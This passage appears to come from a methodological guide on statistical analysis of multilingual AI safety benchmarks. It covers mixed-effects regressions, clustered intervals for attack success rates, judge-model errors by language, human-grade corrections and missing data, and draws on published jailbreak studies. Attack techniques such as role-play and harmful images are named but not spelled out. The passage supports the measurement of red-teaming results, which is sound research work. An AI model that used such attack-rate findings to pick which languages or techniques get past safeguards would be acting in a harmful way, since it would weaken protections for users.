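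Baayen and colleagues used a toy dataset in which three people respond to three words under two conditions. Their first model let each person have a different average speed and a different reaction to the condition. The software estimated the correlation between these two at exactly −1, a sign that 18 responses are too few to estimate so many parameters. They dropped the individual reactions because doing so did not make the fit significantly worse (p = 0.23).

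Researchers came to disagree about whether analysts should remove terms in this way. In 2013, Barr and colleagues argued for fitting the "maximal" regression, which includes every random slope the design allows, and simplifying it only if the software fails to find a solution. Leaving out a real slope produces false positives, as in the example of the ten repeated responses.

Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, replied that unnecessary slopes also have a cost. (Baayen and Bates are among the co-authors.) They simulated 50 people responding to 20 items in two conditions, 10,000 times. When no person or item reacted differently to the condition, the results were:

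| Regression | False positives | Real effects detected |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal | 3.0% | 36.4% |
| Random intercepts only | 5.1% | 45.5% |

Matuschek and colleagues then gradually made the individual reactions larger and used a statistical test to choose which terms to keep. This procedure detected more real effects than the maximal regression when the reactions were small, and its false positive rate was similar to the maximal regression's worst rate. They also complained that journals and reviewers had turned "keep it maximal" into a rule and ignored the more careful discussion behind it.

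Their argument has less force for safety benchmarks because it concerns studies with a few dozen items, and they acknowledge that much larger experiments may be different. A benchmark with 300 seeds can usually support the two slope terms in the command above, and there is good reason to expect the effect of language to vary by seed. Dropping a term because a test failed to detect it has little benefit and risks making the intervals too narrow.

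The maximal model replaces the first two terms with (0 + language | seed), which gives each language its own variance and each pair of languages its own correlation. With ten languages, that makes 55 parameters. The simpler model has two and assumes that all pairs of languages are equally correlated. If English agrees closely with Spanish but hardly at all with Yoruba, the simpler model's intervals will be somewhat too wide for the English-Spanish gap and too narrow for the English-Yoruba gap. The paired calculation for each gap avoids that assumption and is quick to do.

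Many published analyses include only a random intercept for each prompt. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), for example, tested prompts in different modalities and search settings, over repeated runs, and gave each prompt one intercept. If search changes the answers to some prompts much more than to others, the confidence intervals for the average effect of search will be too narrow.

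### What one response per seed and language can identify

The invented dataset covers one model, with one response in each cell of the table. A regression on these 3,000 zeros and ones can estimate the rate in each language, the variance of the seed intercepts, and how closely any two languages agree.

It can't estimate the variance of r_ij, because a single response doesn't distinguish a seed's lasting reaction to a language from chance. If an analyst includes (1 | seed:language) anyway, the regression has one random effect for every row, and a larger variance for those effects can be offset almost exactly by larger coefficients elsewhere. The estimated variance then depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve, so it is best to leave the term out and fit:

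success ~ language + (1 | seed)

Leaving out r_ij does no harm to claims about seeds like these, because the regression treats every disagreement between languages as noise, whatever its cause. Omitting the term makes intervals too narrow only when several responses share a cell, either because one model answers repeatedly or because several models answer the same variant. Having several responses per cell also makes r_ij estimable, so the term can be included whenever it is needed.

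With several models and one response from each, the regression can estimate both slope terms, but it can't separate chance from a seed's reaction to a particular combination of language and model without repeated responses from the same model.

### From log-odds to an attack success rate

If all ten languages in the invented dataset had the same attack success rate, the average coefficient would be about −2.08 and the standard deviation of the seed intercepts about 1.77. Converting −2.08 to a probability gives 11%, although the attack success rate is 20%.

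Both figures are correct. The 11% is the conditional rate, the success probability of a seed in the middle of the distribution (s_i = 0), while the attack success rate is an average over all seeds. A seed one standard deviation above the middle succeeds 42% of the time and a seed one standard deviation below it succeeds 2% of the time, so the seeds above the middle raise the average by more than those below reduce it.

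To obtain the attack success rate from the regression, the analyst has to average over seeds:

1. Draw a large number of values for s_i from a bell curve with the estimated standard deviation.
2. Add the language's coefficient to each value and convert the result to a probability.
3. Average the probabilities.

If the regression also contains r_ij or t_ik, each draw must include those effects. To get an interval, the analyst repeats the calculation over many plausible values of the coefficients and variances and takes the middle 95% of the resulting averages. Software often reports the conditional rate by default. In a benchmark where few attacks succeed, this rate is lower than the attack success rate, so it makes the model look safer.

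Odds ratios change as well. In the earlier example, the attack success rate was 12% in English and 24% in Swahili, so the odds in Swahili were 2.3 times those in English. With a seed standard deviation of 1.77, the regression would give a ratio of about 3.25. This ratio applies to any single seed, and averaging over seeds that differ widely brings it closer to 1. A reader who applies 3.25 to the English rate of 12% would get 31% for Swahili instead of 24%.

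The correlation between responses also takes a different value on the log-odds scale:

log-odds correlation = seed variance / (seed variance + π²/3)

The constant π²/3, about 3.29, is the variance of the standard logistic distribution, which describes the remaining randomness on this scale. In the invented dataset, the log-odds correlation is 3.13 / 6.42, or 0.49, while the correlation between the zeros and ones is 0.3. Entering 0.49 into the design-effect formula would give a design effect of 5.4 instead of 3.7, and an effective number of 557 instead of 811.

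The second correlation also depends on the success rate, so it can't be calculated from the first alone. With a seed standard deviation of 1.77, the correlation between the 0/1 scores is about 0.35 at a success rate of 50%, 0.30 at 20% and 0.18 at 5%. An analyst who takes a seed variance from another benchmark should therefore convert it to a correlation using the success rate expected in the new one.

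### When languages can be random

Replacing the fixed language effects with `(1 | language)` treats the languages as a sample. Baayen and colleagues point out that researchers rarely study every language they could have studied, which is a reason to use random language effects when a claim covers languages in general. This is reasonable with a few dozen languages from a population the analyst can describe, such as all those offered by a translation service. If rates depend strongly on how much training data a language has, the model should include the amount of data as a fixed effect, so that only the remaining differences are random.

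Ten languages are too few to estimate precisely how much languages vary. Even if their rates are normally distributed and sampling error is negligible, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. With only two languages, there is no point in fitting a random effect for language.

Random language effects also pull the estimated rates for extreme languages towards the average, which is called partial pooling. Suppose the average rate is 20%, rates vary between languages with a standard deviation of 6 points, and one language has an observed rate of 30%. The regression would estimate that language's rate at about 29% with 300 seeds, but about 25% with 30 seeds. Partial pooling offsets the upward bias from singling out the highest of several rates, but it understates the danger if the language's rate really is exceptionally high. When a report names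 specific languages, it should also give their unpooled rates.

### A study of English and Mexican Spanish

*Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren et al., 2026) uses mixed-effects regressions to compare attacks in US English and Mexican Spanish. The benchmark has 363 scenarios, which 26 experienced testers wrote in English. Two native speakers translated them and a third checked the translations. Each scenario has a text-only version and a version with an image. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni each responded to both versions, giving 363 × 2 × 4 = 2,904 responses per language.

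Nine Americans each rated every English response for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, and nine Mexicans did the same for the Spanish responses, for a total of 52,272 ratings. A rating above 1 counted as a successful attack, so the attack success rate is the share of ratings above 1. Ford and colleagues fitted one regression to the harm ratings and another to whether each rating counted as a success. Both regressions had random intercepts for the 363 scenarios and the 18 raters, but no random slopes.

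The scenario intercepts had a standard deviation of 1.74 in the regression for attack success. If we ignore differences between raters, scenarios account for 1.74² / (1.74² + 3.29), or about 48%, of the variance on the log-odds scale. The four models' average log-odds have a standard deviation of about 1, so scenario mattered more than model, as Ford and colleagues say. At a success rate of 20%, a standard deviation of 1.74 would give a correlation of about 0.29 between binary outcomes for the same scenario, nearly the same as in the invented dataset.

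The last column compares the odds of a more harmful rating in Spanish with those in English, with 95% intervals:

| Model | Attack success, English | Attack success, Spanish | Harm ratings, Spanish vs English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.3% | 11.4% | 1.06 (0.66 to 1.71) |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 11.2% | 0.55 (0.34 to 0.86) |
| Pixtral Large | 50.5% | 32.0% | 0.39 (0.24 to 0.61) |
| Qwen Omni | 31.2% | 35.6% | 1.33 (0.86 to 2.16) |

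#### Separate raters for each language

In all four intervals, the upper end is about 2.5 times the lower end, although the models' success rates differ greatly. In intervals that compare two models in the same language, where the same nine people rate both, the upper end is only about 1.2 times the lower. The uncertainty about language therefore comes mostly from having nine raters in each panel, and adding scenarios would hardly reduce it. Doubling the number of raters in both panels would reduce the factor of 2.5 to about 1.9.

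The random rater intercepts account for the chance that these nine Mexican raters were stricter or more lenient than Mexican raters in general, but not for a difference between Mexican and American raters as groups. No rater judged both languages, so the estimated effect of prompt language includes any such difference. If greater leniency among Mexican raters multiplied the odds by 0.55, GPT-5 would have no language gap and Claude's odds would be 1.9 times as high in Spanish as in English. Settling this would require some raters, such as bilingual people, to judge responses in both languages.

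Ford and colleagues note that the two panels had similar internal agreement, 71% in English and 74% in Spanish, but equally consistent panels can still apply different standards. Their stronger argument is that if one panel were more lenient in general, all four models' success rates would move in the same direction, whereas Pixtral's fell in Spanish and Qwen's rose. This is good evidence that the language gap differs between models, but it doesn't establish the size of the gap for any one of them.

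#### Figures that compare two gaps

The paper also reports odds ratios for attack success of 0.38 (0.30 to 0.47) for Pixtral and 0.53 (0.42 to 0.67) for GPT-5. Based on the paper's tables, these appear to compare each model's language gap with Claude's, although the paper describes them as the effect of Spanish on each model. On prompts with images, Pixtral's odds of a successful attack were 16.5 times Claude's in English and 6.2 times Claude's in Spanish, and 6.2 / 16.5 is 0.38. The same calculation for GPT-5 gives 0.53. Because each ratio compares two language gaps, the raters' general strictness cancels, which explains the narrow intervals.

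The ratios for types of attack are also relative to a reference technique. The paper's central finding is that attacks based on wording become less effective in Spanish while attacks based on harmful images become more effective. But the ratio of 0.45 for role-play measures the change relative to adding noise to the prompt, and the ratio of 1.58 for harmful images measures the change relative to embedding text in an image. These ratios are evidence that the relative effectiveness of the techniques changed, but they don't show whether either kind of attack became more or less effective in absolute terms.

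#### Random intercepts only

Without random slopes, the regression assumes that Spanish has the same effect on every scenario of the same type, apart from chance. It also has no term for the individual response, so it treats nine ratings of one text as nearly independent evidence about the model that wrote it.

This omission makes little difference to the gap between languages in a single model, because most of the uncertainty comes from the raters. If the effect of Spanish varied across scenarios with a standard deviation of 2 on the log-odds scale, the interval for Pixtral's harm ratings would be only about a tenth wider.

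The comparisons between types of attack are much more sensitive, since each type has few scenarios and the raters' strictness cancels. Suppose that the reactions have a standard deviation of 1:

| Change from English to Spanish | Scenarios compared | Published interval | Approximate interval with varying reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play, relative to added noise | 127 and 33 | 0.36 to 0.56 | 0.29 to 0.70 |
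| Harmful image, relative to embedded text | 63 and 89 | 1.33 to 1.87 | 1.1 to 2.3 |

The role-play result would remain clear up to a standard deviation of about 2. The image result would stop being clear at about 1.3, which is less than the 1.74 by which scenarios differ in general.

The same omission affects the reported reversal in the models' ranking. In Spanish, Qwen's success rate was 3.6 points higher than Pixtral's, and the regression gives this difference a narrow interval. But each model produced only 726 Spanish responses. If raters mostly agreed about each response, the standard error of the difference is roughly 2 to 2.5 points, and the interval includes zero or comes very close to it. There is far better evidence that the gap changed, since Pixtral was 19.3 points worse than Qwen in English and 3.6 points better in Spanish, a difference of 22.9 points. The two models were clearly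 much closer in Spanish, but it is uncertain whether their ranking reversed.

Ford and colleagues released their ratings, so anyone can check this. Averaging the ratings for each scenario and taking paired differences between the models would require no assumptions about slopes.

### When the regression agrees with clustered standard errors

For the average rate in a complete table, a regression on percentages and the clustered formula give the same answer. In the invented dataset, the variance is 0.048 between seeds and 0.112 within them. The regression's standard error is √(0.048/300 + 0.112/3,000), or 1.40 points, the same as before. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* shows that the two methods agree when all responses in a cluster are equally correlated and the correlation is the same in every cluster. A logistic regression should also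 come close once the analyst averages its results over seeds.

The same paper describes two ways a regression can go wrong without an obvious error. The first is a singular fit, in which the software estimates a random effect's variance as exactly zero. This happened in an early version of the paper's simulation, and the regression treated all responses as independent even though the simulated data were clustered. Standard errors computed directly from the clustered formula averaged about 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1 times the naive ones in three settings. An estimated seed variance of zero is therefore a reason to calculate the clustered standard error, because translations of the same request may still be related.

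The second is a missing term. The paper's comparison of six models uses questions from 14 subjects, and the first regression had a random intercept only for the subject. The standard error for a difference between two models was 1.57 points, about what it would be if each model had answered different questions. Adding a random intercept for each question lowered it to 1.30 points, close to the paired value of 1.28. Some questions are hard for every model, so the regression needs this term to account for which answers belong to the same question.

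For clustered questions, including translated items, the paper recommends:

score ~ model + (1 | cluster) + (1 | cluster:question)

In a translated benchmark, each original prompt (the seed) defines a cluster, and its translations (the variants) are the questions in that cluster. This formula is still incomplete if the claim extends to similar seeds outside the benchmark. Both random effects are the same for the two models, so they cancel when we subtract one model's score from the other's. The regression then treats the remaining differences as independent, even when they come from translations of the same seed.

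In the earlier comparison of a model at 20% with one at 17%, the recommended formula would give a standard error of 0.8 points, the same as for 3,000 independent pairs. The correct figure, from 300 seed-level differences, is 1.4 points. Adding (1 | seed:model) corrects this, because it lets a seed shift the difference between the models by the same amount in all its translations. For two models and a complete table, a regression on percentages with that term reproduces the seed-level standard error exactly.

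An analyst can quickly check for any of these problems by also calculating the main result from seed averages or paired differences. If the regression's interval is much narrower than this seed-level interval, the most likely cause is a missing slope. The analyst should then rely on the seed-level interval until they can explain the difference.

### The case for these regressions at NIST

Keller and colleagues recommend mixed-effects logistic regressions for estimating what they call generalized accuracy. In simulations and on real benchmark results, the regressions gave estimates similar to those of simpler methods, with narrower intervals. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the simple average had the widest intervals, averaging over repeated runs gave narrower ones, and the regression gave the narrowest.

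The extra precision depends on extra assumptions. NIST says the regression must be "well specified", and adds that fitting one gives evaluators some ways to check its assumptions. In a translated benchmark, the most important part of the specification is the random effect for the seed prompt. A regression with a random effect for each translated item but none for the seed would treat the translations as unrelated questions, and its intervals would be too narrow.

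The regression also shows where variation comes from. NIST compares two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On the task about small tables of data, questions differed more in difficulty, but models were more consistent when re-asked the same question. On the task about whether arguments are logically valid, the reverse was true. For a safety benchmark, the same breakdown would show whether a 20% attack success rate comes from a few requests that nearly always work or from many that sometimes do. The estimated item effects can also expose faulty items, such as a seed that succeeds against every model because the request is harmless.

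### Small samples and HiBayES

With few seeds, an ordinary mixed-effects regression estimates the seed variance poorly and often returns zero. A Bayesian version puts a prior on that variance, which keeps the estimate from being exactly zero and includes uncertainty about the variance in the intervals. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework and software for such regressions, developed at the UK AI Security Institute. They are intended particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, which are common when a single run of an AI agent is expensive.

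One of their examples also applies to safety benchmarks. They tested four models on the 165 tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, with about ten attempts per task. On most tasks, a model either passed every time or failed every time. A regression in which each task's success probability follows a beta distribution predicted these results better than an ordinary logistic regression. A translated benchmark has a similar pattern when many seeds never succeed and a few always do. For such data, the analyst should also fit the beta version and check whether the interval changes.

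The framework's priors need checking when it is applied to a new kind of data. In the GAIA example, Luettgau and colleagues used a prior that puts 95% of its weight on a standard deviation between tasks below about 1. The standard deviation is 1.77 between seeds in the invented dataset and 1.74 between scenarios in the English and Spanish study. If a regression used that prior for its only seed effect, 20 seeds might not be enough to overcome it, and the interval for the average rate would be too narrow. In two other examples, the prior for the standard deviation between groups of tasks puts 95% of its weight below 0.2. That would be far too tight for languages, since ChatGPT's English and Bengali rates in MultiJail were 4.1 apart on the log-odds scale. Ford and colleagues used a wider prior for their random effects, with an 18% chance of a standard deviation above 1.74.

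Luettgau and colleagues also propose treating two models as performing equally well if one model's interval lies inside the other's. This rule is unreliable in small samples. With 20 seeds, one model might have an interval of 9% to 31% and another 12% to 28%, so a researcher following the rule would conclude that they are equal, although their true rates could be 15 points apart. To claim equality, a researcher needs an interval for the difference that is narrow enough to exclude any gap that would matter.

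## Checking for translation, grading and missing-data errors

Translation and grading errors that vary from seed to seed widen the interval. An error that pushes many cells in one language in the same direction shifts that language's rate, and no clustering correction detects the shift.

Suppose such an error adds 4 points to the gap between English and Zulu in the invented dataset. The standard error of the gap is 2.7 points, so the 95% interval would contain the true gap in only 69% of repetitions. Collecting more data makes this problem worse. With 1,200 seeds, the standard error would halve and the interval would contain the true gap in 17% of repetitions.

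### Translation errors

Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, measured how scores on translated tests vary with translation errors. Their material came from three general benchmarks of knowledge, science and mathematics, which the DeepL system had translated into 20 European languages. They analysed 651 pairs of item and language, with answers from eight open models, for a total of 4,993 observations. The analysis had four steps:

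1. Four language models and one specialised tool separately marked the errors in each translation.
2. GPT-5.2 marked oddities in the English originals, so that the analysis would not blame the translation for them.
3. A logistic regression predicted whether a model answered the translated item correctly. It allowed for source oddities, for whether the same model had solved the English original, and for language, benchmark and model.
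4. A bootstrap redrew whole items with all their translations and answers.

Accuracy was 5.6 to 7.5 points lower on translations with at least one error, depending on which of the four language models annotated the errors. Among items that the tested model had solved in English, the gap was 6.1 to 10.7 points. For 63% of the observations, GPT-5.2 flagged at least one error in the translation, which implies an average loss of about 4.3 points across all observations. One Romanian translation of a shopping problem changed pounds to kilograms but left the prices unchanged.

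The study is correlational. A long, awkward question may be both harder to translate correctly and harder to answer, and the English result only partly controls for that difficulty. The ranking of the eight models hardly changed when Thellmann and colleagues removed the estimated effect of the errors, so translation errors probably threaten comparisons between languages more than comparisons between models.

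These figures don't come from safety benchmarks and don't carry over to attack success rates. A translation error in a mathematics problem usually makes a correct answer less likely, but an error in a harmful request can raise or lower the attack success rate. Softer wording may avoid a refusal, while a translation that loses the harmful meaning gives the model nothing harmful to help with. Even a perfect translation can be unsuitable if the law differs. In a multilingual test by government AI safety institutes, the Canadian team noted that copyright in *The Waste Land* had expired in Canada, so a prompt about copying it didn't test misuse there.

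### Judges that are less accurate in some languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes that test, which covered two open models in ten languages. Human annotators disagreed with the judge model on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on no more than 5% in four other languages. In the most common type of disagreement, the judge accepted a response that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content. Few people checked each language, so some of the disagreement may be human error.

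In TukaBench, the benchmark for African languages, Akinode and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's grades with the majority view of three native speakers. GPT-4.1's grades matched the majority view on 79.8% of responses in Swahili and 57.0% in Amharic. Grades from two other judges, Gemini 3.5 and Opus 5, matched it on only 62.6% and 60.1% of responses in Amharic.

A judge's general ability in a language poorly predicts how accurately it grades in that language. According to *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), the model Tiny-Aya ranked first on a Korean knowledge test and last at judging safety in Korean. Many studies still do not check the judge separately in each language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists some that relied on a judge's reliability in English and others that pooled the languages.

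In an invented example, the model gives harmful help on 60 of 300 seeds in both languages, but the judge makes more mistakes in Zulu, which creates a false gap between the measured rates.

| | English | Zulu |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses that the judge catches | 57 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Safe responses that the judge marks as harmful | 6 of 240 | 36 of 240 |
| Successes according to the judge | 63 (21%) | 84 (28%) |

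If the true outcomes have a correlation of 0.3 and the judge's errors are independent, the paired interval for the 7-point gap is 0.7 to 13.3 points. The analyst would find a significant difference between two languages in which the model is equally safe.

The share of harmful responses that the judge catches is its sensitivity (95% in English, 80% in Zulu). The share of safe responses that it passes is its specificity (97.5% and 85%). The rate according to the judge is then

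judged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

False alarms matter most when attacks rarely succeed. If the true success rate were 1% in both languages, the rate measured with this judge would be 3.4% in English and 15.7% in Zulu.

Solving the equation for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

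true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For Zulu this is 0.13 / 0.65, or 20%. With the English sensitivity and specificity it would be 27.6%, and the false gap would remain. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of the same bias when models share one set of accuracy figures.

A judge that is equally strict in every condition does much less damage to comparisons. When Zhou and colleagues replaced one judge with another in the pilot for their component-translation study, the overall unsafe rate rose from 6.4% to 17.4%, but a difference between two sets of prompts changed only from 11.5 to 9.9 points.

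### Correcting the rate with human grades

Prediction-powered inference combines a few human grades with many automatic ones. People grade a random sample of the responses, and the judge grades all of them. For one language, the estimate is

human rate in the sample + λ × (judged rate in the rest − judged rate in the sample)

The weight λ depends on how well the judge's grades track the human ones. If the responses come from separate seeds, its best value is

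λ = covariance of human and judge grades / ((1 + n/N) × variance of judge grades)

where people grade n responses and leave N ungraded.

Suppose people grade 100 of the 300 Zulu responses and find 18 harmful. The judge marked 25 of the same 100 as harmful and 59 of the other 200, or 29.5%, so the responses people graded were probably a little safer than the rest. With the error rates above, λ is about 0.34, and the estimated harmful rate is 18 + 0.34 × (29.5 − 25), or 19.5%.

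The gain in precision depends on the judge:

| Grades used | Standard error, English | Standard error, Zulu |
|---|---|---|
| 100 human grades | 4.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 100 human grades and the judge | 2.7 points | 3.5 points |
| 300 human grades | 2.3 points | 2.3 points |

Combined with the judge's grades, the 100 human grades are as informative as about 222 human grades alone in English, but only 129 in Zulu. The languages where the judge is worst therefore need the most human grading. Arawjo suggests that a judge is good enough to use if the squared correlation between its grades and human grades is at least 0.4, and too poor if it is below 0.2. Here it is 0.83 in English and 0.34 in Zulu. Arawjo's minimum of 15 items also applies to human grades, so an analyst who corrects each language separately needs at least 15 in each. If 20% of responses are harmful, 15 responses would include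 only about three harmful ones.

The correction is still needed when the judge's agreement with human labels is high. In an audit of 185 responses by Zhou and colleagues, the main judge matched the human reference on unsafe content 96% of the time, but it marked 20 responses as unsafe where the reference had 15.

For a pooled rate, the human and automatic grades share seeds, and ordinary prediction-powered inference ignores this. Broska and Howes (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, tested the effect of ignoring shared clusters on 67,062 frames from 2,266 Japanese television broadcasts. They used face recognition and a limited number of human labels to estimate how often the prime minister was on screen. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true share 25% to 54% of the time. Intervals from their cluster-robust formula contained it 93% to 95% of the time, except in one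 setting with few labelled broadcasts, where the figure was 88%.

Another solution is a cluster bootstrap that resamples whole seeds, with their automatic grades and any human ones, and recalculates the correction for every language in each redraw. The correction has to be recalculated because treating it as fixed understates the standard error. In Zulu, subtracting a fixed 8 points from the judged rate gives a standard error of 2.6 points, but the correct figure is 3.9 because the 8 points are themselves an estimate from 100 human grades.

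Broska and Howes also found that, with 5% of frames labelled, labelling whole broadcasts gave nearly twice the error of spreading the same number of labels over all broadcasts. For a pooled attack success rate, 1,000 human grades should therefore cover as many of the 300 seeds as possible, with enough grades in each language. For a gap between two languages, people should grade the same seeds in both, to keep the benefit of pairing. In either case, this method requires random selection, so people can't grade only the responses that the judge flagged.

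Human graders can also differ between languages, as with the separate rater panels in the English–Spanish study, and the correction would carry any such difference into the result.

### When incomprehension looks like safety

If a model misunderstands a harmful request and gives a useless answer, TukaBench's attack success rate counts a failed attack, just as it does for a refusal. The separate label for deflected answers makes it possible to see how often this happens. Native speakers graded five models' responses to the same 50 prompts:

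| Language | Refused | Gave harmful help | Deflected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 61.6% | 29.2% | 9.2% |
| Amharic | 15.2% | 21.6% | 63.2% |

Attack success rates were somewhat lower in Amharic than in Swahili, but the models refused four times as often in Swahili. The three graders each chose a different label for 36 of the 250 Amharic responses. The published shares add up to 100% of the 250, so the 36 must be counted in one of the columns. If all 36 were in the last column, clear deflections would still make up 48.8% of the Amharic responses.

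If a model gives safe responses only because it doesn't understand the prompts well, that safety may disappear as models improve. On the 343 newly written prompts in Amharic, Grok-3 deflected 50.2% and gave harmful help on 13.1%, while the later Grok-4.3 deflected 27.4% and gave harmful help on 18.4%.

A deflection may be a deliberate evasion or a failure to understand the prompt, and harmless prompts help to distinguish the two. GPT-4o deflected 13% of TukaBench's harmless prompts in English and 39% in Amharic. Deliberate evasion is unlikely when the request is harmless, so most of that increase probably comes from poor comprehension.

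Leaving deflections out of the denominator creates a different problem: the unsafe rate then describes only the prompts that produced a valid answer, which may differ in kind from the rest. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), GPT-4o graded 311 Swahili responses from Llama-3-8B and found 129 unsafe, 88 safe and 94 invalid. The unsafe rate is 41% of all responses but 59% of the valid ones. English had no invalid responses, so its rate is the same either way. Reporting all three shares as percentages of all responses is clearer.

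Automatic filters catch only some faulty answers. For Minionese, Ifebi and colleagues excluded responses that were very short, had garbled characters or were in an unexpected language. Nearly all responses passed, but these filters can't detect a fluent answer to the wrong question.

### Seeds that drop out

Paired comparisons are simplest with a complete table, so researchers often drop every seed that lacks a valid result in any condition. In the component-translation study, this reduced 300 sampled requests to 190:

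| Type or source of request | Sampled | After the first stage | Analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 45 | 28 | 0 |
| Chemical and biological | 20 | 17 | 3 |
| Misinformation | 34 | 25 | 20 |
| Illegal activities | 48 | 42 | 40 |
| Cybercrime | 48 | 40 | 39 |
| Harassment | 21 | 20 | 20 |
| General harm | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| AdvBench, a separate source | 69 | 60 | 56 |
| Total | 300 | 245 | 190 |

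Zhou and colleagues first kept a request only if at least two of three annotating models agreed on where its two parts began and ended. They then used another model to check whether each of the nine language versions preserved the original intent. A request stayed only if all nine versions passed this check and some simpler ones.

The losses were far from random. The checking model rejected 207 of the 252 copyright versions, including 24 English prompts that were identical to the originals, so translation can't explain all the rejections. It returned empty replies instead of verdicts for 14 of the 17 chemical and biological requests, perhaps because of its safety training. The results therefore provide no evidence about copyright requests and very little about chemical and biological ones.

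Dropping seeds can change a rate even if the model's behaviour stays the same. Suppose attacks succeed on 50% of copyright requests, 5% of chemical and biological ones, and 20% of the others. The rate would be 23.5% for the 300 sampled requests and 19.8% for the 190 that remain. An interval around 19.8% would describe requests like those 190. Weighting can't restore the original mixture, because no copyright requests remain and each remaining chemical or biological request would have to represent almost seven from the original sample.

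Adding languages also leaves fewer seeds with complete results. If 5% of responses are missing at random in each of ten languages, only about 60% of seeds have responses in all ten. To estimate the gap between two languages, the analyst can use every seed with results in both, but the gaps for different language pairs will then be based on somewhat different sets of seeds.

Even a few missing responses can change the results. Gemini returned no text for ten of the versions in the main analysis. Counting these as non-refusals would have raised the study's two Gemini contrasts, both about 5.3 points, by 1.0 and 1.5 points. Length limits can cause similar errors. With a limit of 1,024 tokens (the word fragments that models process), 10% of Gemini's responses were cut off, and the share varied by 6.8 points between language versions. Raising the limit to 4,096 tokens reduced the share cut off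 to 0.8%.

### Checks before computing an interval

1. **Count the cells.** The labels in each language should add up to the number of seeds, minus any documented gaps. In the table of Llama-3-8B responses mentioned above, the Javanese row adds up to 335 under both judges, although MultiJail has 315 seeds.
2. **List what is missing.** Count empty, blocked, cut-off and ungraded responses by language and type of harm. Cochran's Q can test whether the gaps depend on language. Then compare the types of harm before and after any filtering.
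3. **Check the translations.** Native speakers should read a random sample in each language without seeing the model's responses, and mark prompts that have lost their harmful meaning. If many have, they should check the rest, and the analyst should recalculate each gap without the affected seeds in either language.
4. **Test comprehension.** Send harmless prompts in every language and compare the deflection rates.
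5. **Check the judge in each language.** People should grade a random sample without seeing the judge's verdicts. Record missed harm and false alarms separately. In the English and Zulu example, 30 human grades per language would reveal about one false alarm in English and four in Zulu, too few to compare reliably, while 100 would reveal about two and 12.
6. **Check the judge's input.** Ifebi and colleagues translated responses into English before grading, but *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) found in preliminary tests that grading was more accurate without translation. Try both on the human-graded sample.
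7. **Try the extremes.** If a language has 57 successes in 285 graded responses and 15 responses are missing, its rate over all 300 seeds lies between 19% and 24%. If the conclusion changes within that range, recover the missing responses first.

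## Judging a published cross-language result

A reader can check a published attack success rate with a calculator, even if the paper gives no interval or gives one that treats every translation as a separate observation. The reader needs the rate, the number of seeds and the number of responses, and most papers report all three.

### The check in five steps

1. Count the seed prompts behind the figure. Count near-duplicate requests only once.
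2. Divide the number of graded responses behind the figure by the number of seeds. This gives L, the variants per seed. A rate for a single language usually has L = 1, however many languages the benchmark covers.
3. Work out what the published interval treated as independent. If the rate is p and the interval extends h on either side, it corresponds to about 1.96² × p(1 − p) / h² independent observations. A result close to the number of responses means that the interval ignores the shared seeds. If the paper gives no interval, calculate the textbook one.
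4. Decide which requests and languages the claim covers. A claim about only the tested prompts needs no widening. A claim about languages in general needs more widening than step 5 provides.
5. Multiply the margin of the textbook interval by the square root of the design effect, √(1 + (L − 1)ρ), using a low, a middle and a high correlation.

Suppose a paper reports the invented dataset as 20%, with an interval of 18.6% to 21.4%. The margin is 1.4 points, so step 3 gives about 3,100 observations, which matches the 3,000 responses apart from rounding. With ten variants per seed, step 5 gives:

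| ρ | Margin multiplied by | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (as published) | 1 | 18.6% to 21.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.38 | 18.0% to 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 1.92 | 17.2% to 22.8% |
| 0.6 | 2.53 | 16.4% to 23.6% |
| 1 (the worst case) | 3.16 | 15.5% to 24.5% |

Many conclusions don't depend on the exact correlation. If the paper says that the rate is below 25%, that holds in every row. If it says that the rate is below 23%, the conclusion fails at 0.6. The correlation at which a widened interval reaches a threshold is

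ρ = ((distance to the threshold / published margin)² − 1) / (L − 1)

For 23% this is ((3 / 1.43)² − 1) / 9, or about 0.38. The reader then only has to judge whether the true correlation is likely higher.

Intervals for the gap between two languages need the opposite correction. Suppose a paper finds rates of 15% and 21% on the same 300 seeds, treats them as separate samples, and reports a gap of 6 points with an interval of −0.1 to 12.1. Multiplying the margin by √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two languages' results, gives 0.2 to 11.8 at ρ = 0.1, 0.9 to 11.1 at 0.3, and 2.1 to 9.9 at 0.6. All three corrected intervals exclude zero, so the data support a difference even though the reported interval includes zero.

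No such shortcut works for a gap between two models over all languages, because the calculation needs the difference on each seed.

### MSafeTemp: intervals from whole seeds

Few multilingual safety papers are as careful as the one by Neuwinger and colleagues. They calculated their intervals by resampling whole seeds, with all their descendants, 2,000 times. They did this for two test sets, the 200 seeds in 60 languages from the English collection HarmBench and another 500 seeds in 44 languages from WildGuardMix. They also kept every prompt derived from a test seed out of their training data.

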